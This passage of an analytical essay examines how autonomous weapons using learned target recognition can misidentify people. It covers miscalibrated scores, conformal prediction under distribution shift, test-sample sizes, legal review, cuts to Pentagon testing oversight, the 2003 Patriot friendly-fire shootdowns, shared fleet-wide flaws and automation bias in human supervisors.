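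The rule depends on *p*, but the weapon has only the score. Suppose the threshold is 0.99, which means a wrongful killing counts 99 times as much as a missed fighter, but after a shift the model is right about only 80% of the people who score 0.99. Attacking 100 of them would kill 20 unarmed people, for a total harm of 20 × 99 = 1,980. Letting all 100 go would miss 80 fighters, for a total harm of 80. The weapon attacks anyway, although by its designers' own valuation attacking does about 25 times as much harm. An 80% chance would justify an attack only if a wrongful killing counted less than four times as much as a missed fighter. The miscalibration has in effect cut the weight from 99 to 4, although no one decided to change it.

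Raising the threshold may help, but choosing the new value requires labelled cases from the new conditions. In the crowd with few armed people, a score calibrated on pictures where half the people were armed would have to exceed about 0.9995 for the true chance that a person is armed to reach 99%. In other cases, there may be no threshold high enough. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers of bacterial DNA on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar species. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a score of at least 0.9 were right.

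### Whether weights can express the doubt rule

A high threshold such as 0.99 only partly puts into practice the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Both make holding fire the default, but they have little else in common.

The *p* in the formula is the probability that a person is armed, but the legal test is whether he is a lawful target. In the invented district, 15 of the 40 people with guns were fighters, and the other 25 were herders and guards. Even if the detector never made a mistake, finding a gun would establish only a 37.5% chance that the person was a fighter. Requiring a 0.99 probability that he is a lawful target would therefore forbid every attack based on the gun alone. If the same threshold applied to the probability that he is armed, it would allow attacks on all 40, and the formula would count those on the herders and guards as successes.

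Weights also depend on things unrelated to the person in view. If a commander expects each missed fighter to do ten times the usual harm, C_FN rises from 1 to 10 and the threshold drops to 99/109, or 0.91. The man with the hoe, at 0.93, is now a target, although the evidence about him hasn't changed. The doubt rule is a presumption about a person's status, and it offers little protection if it gives way whenever the stakes rise. That holds even if, as a defender of weights could reply, soldiers under fire also act on less evidence and a number at least makes this visible.

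Weights seem most useful for questioning a threshold, and a weapon that satisfies the formula does not necessarily satisfy the law. A legal reviewer who learns that a threshold of 0.90 implies weighting a wrongful attack nine times as heavily as a missed target can ask who chose that ratio and whether they would defend it in public.

### What it takes to abstain

The formula compares attacking with holding fire and leaves out the option of looking again. Suppose a second look, including the delay and its consequences, is a tenth as bad as missing a fighter. With the weight of 99, attacking at once is better than looking again only if (1 − *p*) × 99 < 0.1, which raises the threshold for attacking from 0.99 to about 0.999. Letting the person go at once is better than looking again only if *p* is below 0.1. Between these two values, the weapon should abstain and come closer or ask an operator.

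This again assumes that the score equals *p*. Abstaining on middling scores catches cases where the model splits its score between labels, but it misses unfamiliar pictures that get a high score, so developers often add a separate detector for unfamiliar input.

#### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most such detectors are unsuited to identifying unfamiliar pictures. Some measure how far a picture's features, the numbers inside the network just before its last layer, lie from those of the training pictures. But a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Given a picture of a dog and one from a familiar class, the detector rated the dog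 as less familiar 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, because nothing in training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. Likewise, a weapon's model trained without pictures of farm tools doesn't need to learn features that separate a hoe from a rifle.

Other detectors flag an object as unfamiliar when the model's scores are split between labels. They will flag a half-hidden rifle of a familiar type and miss a tripod that the model confidently labels "armed". Selecting the most useful features improved the distance-based detectors by more than 10 percentage points, but the features that worked best on one collection of unfamiliar objects did worse on others. To choose the right features, developers would have to know in advance which unfamiliar objects the weapon will encounter.

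This assessment may be too pessimistic for some uses. Safaei and colleagues' method did well on vehicles seen from 1,000 metres, and detectors of this sort can be useful for catching gross mismatches, such as the wrong sensor or a blinded lens.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to find unfamiliar input generally do worse at spotting errors on familiar input. A developer who reports success at one therefore has to show success at the other separately.

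#### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the model outputs a set of labels instead of one, and the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right label at least as often as the designers specify.

In the simplest version, the developers take, say, 999 labelled pictures not used in training and record the model's score for the correct label of each. For a 99% guarantee, they use the tenth-lowest of these scores as a cut-off. If that is 0.04, the set for a new picture contains every label that scores at least 0.04. The man with the hoe scores 0.93 for "armed" and 0.07 for "unarmed", so his set contains both labels, and a weapon that attacks only when "armed" is the only label in the set would hold fire.

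The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new cases and the calibration cases would be statistically indistinguishable if shuffled together. Even when that holds, the 99% is an average over everyone in view, not over the people attacked. In the crowd of 1,000 with 50 armed, the set may be wrong for ten people. If all ten are unarmed people labelled only "armed", and 40 of the armed people also get that label alone, the weapon attacks 50 people, ten of them unarmed. One attack in five is then wrongful even though the guarantee still holds.

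The average can also hide a group for which the method always fails, such as farmers carrying tools. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a method can reach 90% coverage by covering every familiar case and missing all the new ones. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which develops conformal methods, warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups.

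The coverage guarantee no longer holds once conditions change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it failed when the images changed, and also when only the mix of labels changed. Moving a weapon from a front line to a market town could therefore void the guarantee even in identical light, because the mix of objects may differ. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how far coverage can fall. It used tabular data from the COVID-19 period rather than images, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage across tasks ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% in validation and from 12% to 100% after the shift. Statistical tests detected a shift on every task, so they couldn't distinguish harmless shifts from disastrous ones.

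The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovers part of the lost coverage without labelled pictures from the new conditions, but it produces larger sets. When a model has only two labels, a set with more than one label must contain both, so the weapon would abstain more often. Abstaining is the safer error, but a commander whose weapon keeps abstaining will be tempted to relax the guarantee. The dependable remedy in *Pitfalls* is a fresh calibration set for each new setting, which for a weapon means labelled pictures of armed and unarmed people from the place where it is about to be used.

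## Testing before use

Testers also need labelled pictures from the place of use most of all. If a manufacturer claims that its recognition model has an error rate below 1%, a reviewer should ask which type of error the rate covers, in which conditions and over how many trials it was measured, and why 1% would be good enough.

### Which error, and where

A single error rate mixes false positives (unarmed people classified as armed) with false negatives (armed people classified as unarmed). If a tester shows the model 150 armed and 150 unarmed people, only the 150 unarmed ones provide evidence about false positives. A model that always answered "unarmed" would produce no false positives but miss every armed person, so the reviewer needs both rates. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) writes that preventing one error is arguably as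 important as preventing the other, because the law of war balances military necessity against humanity. That is a good reason to test for both, but the presumption that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt seems to call for a stricter limit on false positives.

The figure also needs a written description of the test conditions, such as "unarmed adults carrying farm tools, filmed from 60 metres up on clear afternoons". Without one, a commander can't tell whether the figure applies to a planned mission.

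### The rule of three

Suppose the tester tries the model on 300 unarmed people in those conditions and it classifies none of them as armed. Its false positive rate may still be above zero. If the model wrongly classifies a share *p* of such people as armed, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This is 4.9% at *p* = 1%, so a model with a false positive rate of 1% or more would pass less than 5% of the time.

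If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p* this is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*, which the rule of three rounds to 3/*n*. An error-free test of 300 trials therefore supports a rate below 1%, and one of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower than the bound.

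If the model makes a mistake, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim.

| Errors in the test | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The trials also have to be independent, and video frames of the same man are not independent trials. Suppose the 300 pictures show ten men, 30 times each, and the model classifies every picture of a given man the same way. The tester then has only ten independent trials, and a test with no errors supports an error rate below 26% rather than below 1%.

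### When conditions multiply

The bound applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. Suppose eight conditions matter, each with two values: day or dusk, clear air or fog, bare ground or snow, a high or low camera angle, near or far, town or country, a person in full view or half hidden, and empty hands or a tool. Running 300 trials for each of the 2^8 = 256 combinations would take 76,800 trials, or 800 eight-hour days for one team at five minutes per trial.

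Even that test can mislead someone who reads it selectively. If the model's true error rate were 1% in every combination, about 13 of the 256 would still produce no errors in 300 trials each. A manufacturer who then sought approval for only those 13 would be choosing combinations that had avoided errors by luck.

Spreading 300 trials over all the combinations requires far less testing, but leaves about one trial for each. The result then bounds only the average error, which can be low even when the error rate in snow is high, as the earlier mixture calculation showed. A compromise is to run 300 trials on each of six combinations, 1,800 in total, chosen so that every pair of values, such as dusk with fog, occurs at least once. This could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as a tool, dusk and a high camera.

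Restricting the weapon's use also makes testing easier. If commanders are forbidden to launch it at dusk or in snow, six conditions remain, which requires testing 64 combinations in a total of 19,200 trials.

A test plan doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed. Arthur Holland Michel, a UN researcher quoted by Brookings, expects that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and verify a system.

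### How low is low enough

The Department of Defense uses the phrase "acceptable levels" without giving a number, and Bo finds no agreement among states on how many errors would make a weapon unlawful. She asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and calls the question complex.

A reviewer can at least work out what a proposed false positive rate would mean in use. In the earlier crowd of 1,000 people, 50 were armed and the model flagged 95% of them. At a rate of 1%, it would also flag 9.5 of the 950 unarmed people, so about one in six flagged people would be unarmed. At 0.1%, about one in fifty would be. But if a group of drones passes over 10,000 unarmed people in a week, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about ten wrongful attacks.

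Pass/fail requirements, such as the proposed tests for protected emblems, need the same scrutiny. A model that spares all 300 marked vehicles in a test could still attack almost one in a hundred marked vehicles in use.

The American advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would have a standard document listing the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. The list of failure modes would probably help a commander most, but a manufacturer has a reason to keep it short, so an outside tester should be able to add to it.

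### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce all 256 combinations overnight. It can show the same man holding a hoe, a rifle or nothing, with everything else unchanged. It can also stage scenes that would be dangerous or impractical with volunteers, such as a surrender under fire.

An error-free run of 76,800 simulated trials bounds the error rate only in the simulator. If the simulator draws rifles with cleaner edges than real ones have, the model may find them too easily. Drawn weapons can also be harder to recognise than real ones, as they were in the Naval Postgraduate School trials. Results will look especially good if the developers trained the model on images from the same simulator.

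The trials may not be independent either, since a simulator might generate thousands of scenes from a dozen human figures and four tools. If its makers didn't think to include a hoe, the system won't be tested on one, however many scenes are run.

Testers can check a simulator by staging some of its scenes with real people and comparing the errors. If the errors match in 20 varied scenes, the simulator is more credible in the others. If they don't, it may still be useful for finding failures that testers can then look for outdoors. Either way, success in simulation needs to be confirmed in the field.

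### After retraining

The 300 trials tested one set of weights, and retraining changes those weights. A manufacturer who adds pictures of snow to the training data may make the model more accurate in snow but less accurate with farm tools.

Running the new version on the old test pictures is quick, and the tester should look closely at every picture on which the two versions disagree. But a pass becomes less informative as testing is repeated. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-trial test by luck. If a manufacturer submits 14 such versions, each tested on fresh people, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. When testers reuse the same pictures, developers who know which ones the last version failed can fix those errors and little else. Testers therefore need to keep some pictures secret and record every failed attempt.

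This problem will become more common. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, report that the US Navy has shown it can update combat software during a deployment. Both are former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, and they favour using faster tools, including AI that generates test cases, alongside experienced testers.

### The legal review

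Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers normally consider how the state expects to use the weapon. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective.

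A rifle passes the last of these tests, even though a soldier can aim it at a civilian. When a weapon selects its own targets, whether it passes depends on how well it recognises them, so the lawyer reviewing it needs the test results. A useful approval would also state the conditions it covers, such as "against armoured vehicles, in open country, by day". Article 36 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

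The legal researcher Joshua Hughes thinks learned target recognition makes this duty much harder to meet, because a model can appear to work as intended when it doesn't. He accepts that some very narrow uses could be lawful, but would keep such models out of fully autonomous weapons unless they could understand the context of a targeting decision and explain their output.

His worry is well founded, since a model that relies on a shortcut can pass an ordinary test. The demand for explanations seems less helpful because heat maps prove little. The requirement to consider context is harder to meet because the label "armed" doesn't include it.

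### American rules and test offices in late 2026

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous weapon, as Just Security notes. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that such weapons work as expected, stay within geographic limits and allow termination. He worried that the rapid update ordered in June would compress testing.

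The Pentagon's independent check is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing examines whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. By law, the office approves test plans and reports results for programmes above either of two cost thresholds, which Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) gives as $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion to buy. A cheap drone with a learned model could fall far below both, so its independent testing may depend on whether the director or the secretary chooses to add it.

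In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office and an end to its contractor support within seven days. Published staffing figures differ in what they count. Defense News reported a staff of 94, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the new limit as 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

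GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. GAO found a greater risk that shortcomings would go undocumented, but it did not identify any fielded weapon with a defect that the office had missed.

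Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. All its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant work that the law didn't require and would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he defended faster purchasing in general, saying that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument has some merit, because if opponents change tactics within weeks, the results of a two-year test may be out of date by the time it ends. But the argument is about risk to the force and its missions, and a rushed recognition model also puts civilians at risk.

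The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 speeds up approval of weapons used against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. The memo doesn't cover weapons aimed at people, but a similar rule for them would raise the question of whether retraining counts as a material change. Retraining doesn't alter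 how a drone looks, and often only a test can show whether the new weights create new risk.

Two days later, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a new portfolio office for development testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill, not yet law, would give a similar command its own operational test authority. The independence of the test office matters more if the same organisation tests a weapon and wants to deploy it.

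The project's leaders wrote on 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems expand. Their letter, as reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, gives no date for the start of operational testing. Combat is a realistic test but a poor way to measure false positives. A unit can usually see that it destroyed a vehicle but may never learn whether a man lying in a distant field was armed. Each false positive in combat also means an attack on an unarmed person.

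### Comparing weapons with soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons may object that soldiers also make mistakes and are not required to pass 76,800 trials. Kevin Jon Heller, whose case Bo presents in order to answer it, argues that soldiers suffer from cognitive biases, negative emotions and situational pressure. He expects machines to target more accurately because they lack these weaknesses. The human viewers in the earlier drone study could have been more accurate, but Maven's published accuracy was lower than that of human analysts, which is evidence against Heller's view, at least for the models of that time.

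Bo replies that the comparison lacks a benchmark, because statistics on human targeting errors are missing. Investigations of civilian deaths can't supply an error rate by themselves. They may show how often misidentification contributed to a death, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times a soldier looked at a farmer and correctly held fire, which nobody counts.

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people misidentify targets. The psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues had people play a video game in which they quickly decided whether to shoot men who held either guns or harmless objects. The researchers could then count how often players shot unarmed men and how often they failed to shoot armed ones. Players were more likely to shoot unarmed men who were Black than unarmed men who were white, so people's errors can follow a pattern too. But the players were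 in no danger and couldn't ask a colleague or wait for a better view, so their error rates don't apply directly to soldiers.

#### Errors that repeat

A weapon with a lower average error rate than soldiers might still not be safer. Suppose 1,000 unarmed people pass through a valley, and ten of them carry hoes. Soldiers mistake 20 of the people (2%) for armed ones, more or less at random. The weapon mistakes all ten people with hoes and nobody else, so its error rate is half the soldiers'. At harvest time, 300 people carry hoes. The soldiers still make about 20 errors, but the weapon makes 300.

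A farmer with a hoe is also at risk every time he goes to work. Unlike a second soldier, who may notice the first one's mistake, a second copy of the same model will give the same answer to the same picture.

The example oversimplifies the soldiers, since real ones would also mistake a hoe for a weapon more often than an empty hand. A repeated error is also easier to fix in one respect, because once someone finds it, the manufacturer can try to correct every copy. That helps only if someone is looking for the error and the military can withdraw the weapon in the meantime.

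#### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would show the weapon and the soldiers the same people in the same conditions, including conditions new to both. Soldiers would have their usual equipment and be allowed to look again. The tester would report false positives and false negatives separately, and break both down by what people were carrying.

A tester would need about 2,300 unarmed people in each group being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level.

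Testing would also need to compare the arrangements a commander could choose. Bo points out that militaries mostly plan to combine people and machines, which makes their errors hard to separate. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. A 2019 report by Larry Lewis, cited by Brookings, found that the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. The pilot died. Counting this as only a human error or only a machine error would leave out either the battery's misidentification or the operator's failure to check it.

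A weapon could detect rifles better than soldiers in a trial and still be worse at choosing lawful targets. Soldiers who missed a few rifles but knew the district's herders by sight would spare herders carrying guns, whom a perfect gun detector would flag.

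## Limits set in advance and human supervision

A commander who knows that a weapon would flag armed herders in a district as targets can forbid it to fly there. When a weapon selects its own targets, limits like this have to take the place of a person checking each attack. How far a commander can rely on a limit depends on what information the weapon uses to apply it.

### What the weapon checks

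Suppose the drone that attacked the man with the hoe was operating under six limits. (The settings are invented.)

| Limit | Setting | At the moment of attack | What the weapon checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 2 km of a crossroads | 1.3 km away | A position fix |
| Duration | 17:00 to 18:00 | 17:42 | A clock |
| Number of attacks | One | None so far | A counter |
| Places never to be struck | At least 200 m from any listed clinic or school | Nearest is 640 m away | A position fix and a stored list |
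| Target category | Armed people | "Armed" | The model's output |
| Minimum score | 0.90 | 0.93 | The model's output |

The attack was within every limit, and the man was unarmed.

Ordinary code can check the area, the time, the number of attacks and the listed places by comparing a measurement with a stored value. A reviewer can read that comparison, and a tester can fly the drone up to the boundary to see whether it turns back. None of these checks depends on what the man is carrying. The checks on the category and the minimum score rely entirely on the model's output, so if the model has mistaken a hoe for a rifle, both start from that mistake. The same model produces the label and the score from the same picture, so the score is not an independent check on the label.

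Ordinary code can fail too, often because its input is wrong. If an enemy falsifies the satellite signal, the drone may calculate that it is inside the area when it isn't. Software can also fail in conditions that nobody thought to test. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts that when F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, the computers on eight of them shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that testing had not revealed.

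An area limit has to apply to the target as well as the drone, but the drone can only estimate the target's position. If it flies at 100 metres and films a man 500 metres away across flat ground, its camera points about 11 degrees below the horizon. A one-degree error in that angle can shift the estimate of his position by 50 metres, possibly across the boundary. Commanders can allow for this by drawing the boundary further in. Raising the minimum confidence score does not provide a similar margin against misidentification, because a model can give a wrong label a score of 0.99.

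Some limits on protected places depend on the model. A weapon can stay 200 metres from a clinic at a known position using only a position fix and an up-to-date list, but to stay away from ambulances it has to recognise them. The US military's C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at its bases, has an easier version of this problem, because a military can keep track of its own aircraft but has no comparable record of where the farmers in a valley are. According to Scharre, C-RAM tracks friendly aircraft and automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around them.

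### How limits affect the harm

Limiting the number of attacks reduces how many unarmed people are attacked, but it does not make any single attack less likely to be on an unarmed person. In the earlier crowd of 1,000 people, half of those the model flagged were unarmed. If a commander allows ten attacks there, about five will be on unarmed people. If the commander allows only one, there is still a 50% chance that it will be on an unarmed person.

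Limits on area and time can do more, because they change who is in the weapon's view. Over a trench line that every civilian has left, the weapon has far fewer people to attack by mistake. But this improvement depends on what the commander knows about the place. If a family walks along the trench an hour later, the weapon can attack them without breaking any limit. In the July 2026 Zaporizhzhia strike, operators reportedly programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, but it most likely selected its final target itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*.

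Scharre measures possible harm by a weapon's "damage potential", the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before anyone can correct it. This depends on its warhead, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how soon an operator can step in. He compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars.

A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already chosen, while a Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the software mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one, the Harpy is more likely than the HARM to encounter it, but each weapon can destroy only one target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles might fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong radars until it had no missiles left. If the same drone needed an operator's approval before each launch,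 the operator could stop it after the first mistake.

The software is equally wrong in all four cases. Scharre's comparison is about safety and assumes that the weapons work properly under most conditions, so it can't show how often they would err. But it gives commanders a good reason to limit the area, time and ammunition when they are unsure of the recognition software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

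The two Patriot shootdowns mentioned earlier killed three airmen. The official inquiries into them show how a system can go wrong even when people have written its classification criteria by hand and an operator can refuse to fire.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as the Patriot's own, were "very broad" because they covered the many different types available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met these criteria, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated a missile coming straight at the battery.

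The attack should have been prevented by identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not send the encrypted reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

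The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

British and American investigators emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry accepted that the aircraft had a fault and that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules, the broad criteria and the crew's training among the causes. The British explanation seems more complete because,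 although a working IFF would have prevented the attack, an aircraft with a faulty one still had to match the criteria before the computer would classify it as a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined the design of the whole Patriot system and recommended giving operators more control. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which would have suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and none of the missiles caused any damage. Slowing the system down could therefore have weakened that defence.

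#### Conflicting accounts of the second shootdown

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The published summary does not explain how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile.

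In Scharre's account, the system falsely detected a missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put Patriot batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches. An operator switched the battery to "ready", either unaware or forgetting that it was in an automatic firing mode, and it fired. Its missile may then have locked on to the F/A-18 because the aircraft happened to be nearby.

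These accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered the launch. Larry Lewis's report gives another version, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation. Central Command's finding is the official one, but it does not explain the original misidentification. Scharre drew partly on correspondence with John Hawley, an Army researcher who studied Patriot. If Scharre is right, the standby limit failed because the operator lifted it without realising what would follow.

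#### What learning adds

The Patriot computer applied criteria people had chosen but produced a result nobody wanted. Learned target recognition makes this kind of failure harder to foresee and fix.

After the Tornado was lost, investigators could see that its descent matched the criteria. The British board could also recommend basing the criteria on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. An engineer could then work out which other aircraft would still fit the revised criteria. A learned model has no written criteria that investigators could compare with the picture of the hoe or correct afterwards.

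A reviewer who read the Patriot criteria before the war could also have asked whether a friendly aircraft coming in to land would meet them, but nobody can ask the same of a shortcut until they suspect that the model has learned one.

### A hundred drones with one flaw

Suppose a commander launches 100 drones running the same model, each with a 1% chance of attacking an unarmed person. If their errors are independent, one drone's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make one. At the other extreme, all the drones share one flaw, and the day's conditions trigger it in either all of them or none.

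| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones that err | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more err | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | Practically zero | 1% |

These two fleets look the same in a test report that gives only the average error rate. Trials may even make the fleet with the shared flaw look safer. If testers launch it on 20 separate days, they have an 82% chance of seeing no errors.

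Real fleets probably fall in between, but even partly shared errors make a mass failure far more likely. If half of each drone's 1% chance of error comes from a shared flaw and half from independent errors, the chance that ten or more err together is about 0.5%. That is over 60,000 times the chance if all errors were independent.

Scharre argues that a basic difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers is that weapons of one type could all make the same mistake at once. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so, because people in the same situation reach different conclusions. He therefore wants militaries to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together, even if each is less likely to fail than a weapon under human control.

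He may overstate how differently people behave after the same training. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, operators in three places made the same mistake. They also treated the second battery's report as confirmation of the first. If each battery mistook a plane for a missile 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so only once in 10,000 cases. If the same interference or software problem affected both, the second report would add almost no evidence. A commander who sends a second drone to confirm the first one's finding should ask whether the second uses a different model or at least a different sensor.

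Allowing each drone only one attack does little about a flaw that all the drones share, because 100 drones can still make 100 wrongful attacks. A commander could launch ten, examine the results and then decide about the other 90. The flaw would cause ten wrongful attacks instead of 100, but only if someone discovers in time that the dead were unarmed, which an aerial picture taken after the explosion may not show.

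### What a supervisor can do in time

In April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, a US aircrew was steering a guided weapon towards a suspected radar site in Serbia. Scharre quotes an account in which the picture from the weapon's nose became clear 12 seconds before impact and appeared to show a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the crew steered it into an empty field. The recording later showed the church but no radar that anyone could positively identify.

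That crew was watching a single weapon and had direct control of it, which is a different task from supervising several autonomous drones. If ten drones each flag 95 people an hour, one supervisor who has to approve or reject every person flagged has less than four seconds for each.

A weapon that needs approval to attack holds fire if the supervisor does not respond in time, but if the supervisor can only veto, the attack goes ahead. Suppose a drone attacks eight seconds after it classifies someone. The picture takes one second to reach the supervisor, who needs six seconds to look and decide, and the veto takes two seconds to travel back. The veto arrives a second too late, even though the supervisor made the right decision without delay. Scharre compares this to giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed, which he calls "merely the illusion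 of control".

Supervisors also need to know when their equipment isn't working. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet that its crew mistook for an anti-ship cruise missile. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning to their carrier and did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". Word of possible friendly fire spread over the next few minutes, but no orders followed.

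A drone supervisor who sees only the 40-pixel picture of the man with the hoe may be no better than the model at identifying the hoe. Human supervision helps most when the supervisor has information the model lacks, such as a longer video, a view from another angle, or a report that farmers are harvesting nearby.

Scharre mainly emphasises a supervisor's ability to stop a failure from continuing. Human approval did not prevent Patriot batteries from shooting down the Tornado and the F/A-18, but people could halt the batteries once they realised something was wrong. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft, since the conditions behind the loss of the Tornado were likely to recur. Another dangerous encounter followed soon afterwards, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired at the battery. But the ability to halt a failing weapon,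 like a limit on its ammunition, can only reduce the total harm and does not protect the first person the weapon wrongly selects.

### Automation bias

Even a supervisor who has time to check a machine's output may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Scharre reports that an internal Army investigation of the Patriot shootdowns criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". The crews' training had encouraged that trust, so they had not simply been careless.

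Psychologists have also produced the effect in experiments. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared volunteers who did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, volunteers who had its help were more likely to miss the event than those working alone. Volunteers also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

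Those volunteers were not in combat, so their error rates would not apply to drone supervisors. The supervisors' task may well be harder in one respect, because they often lack a second instrument that is always right.

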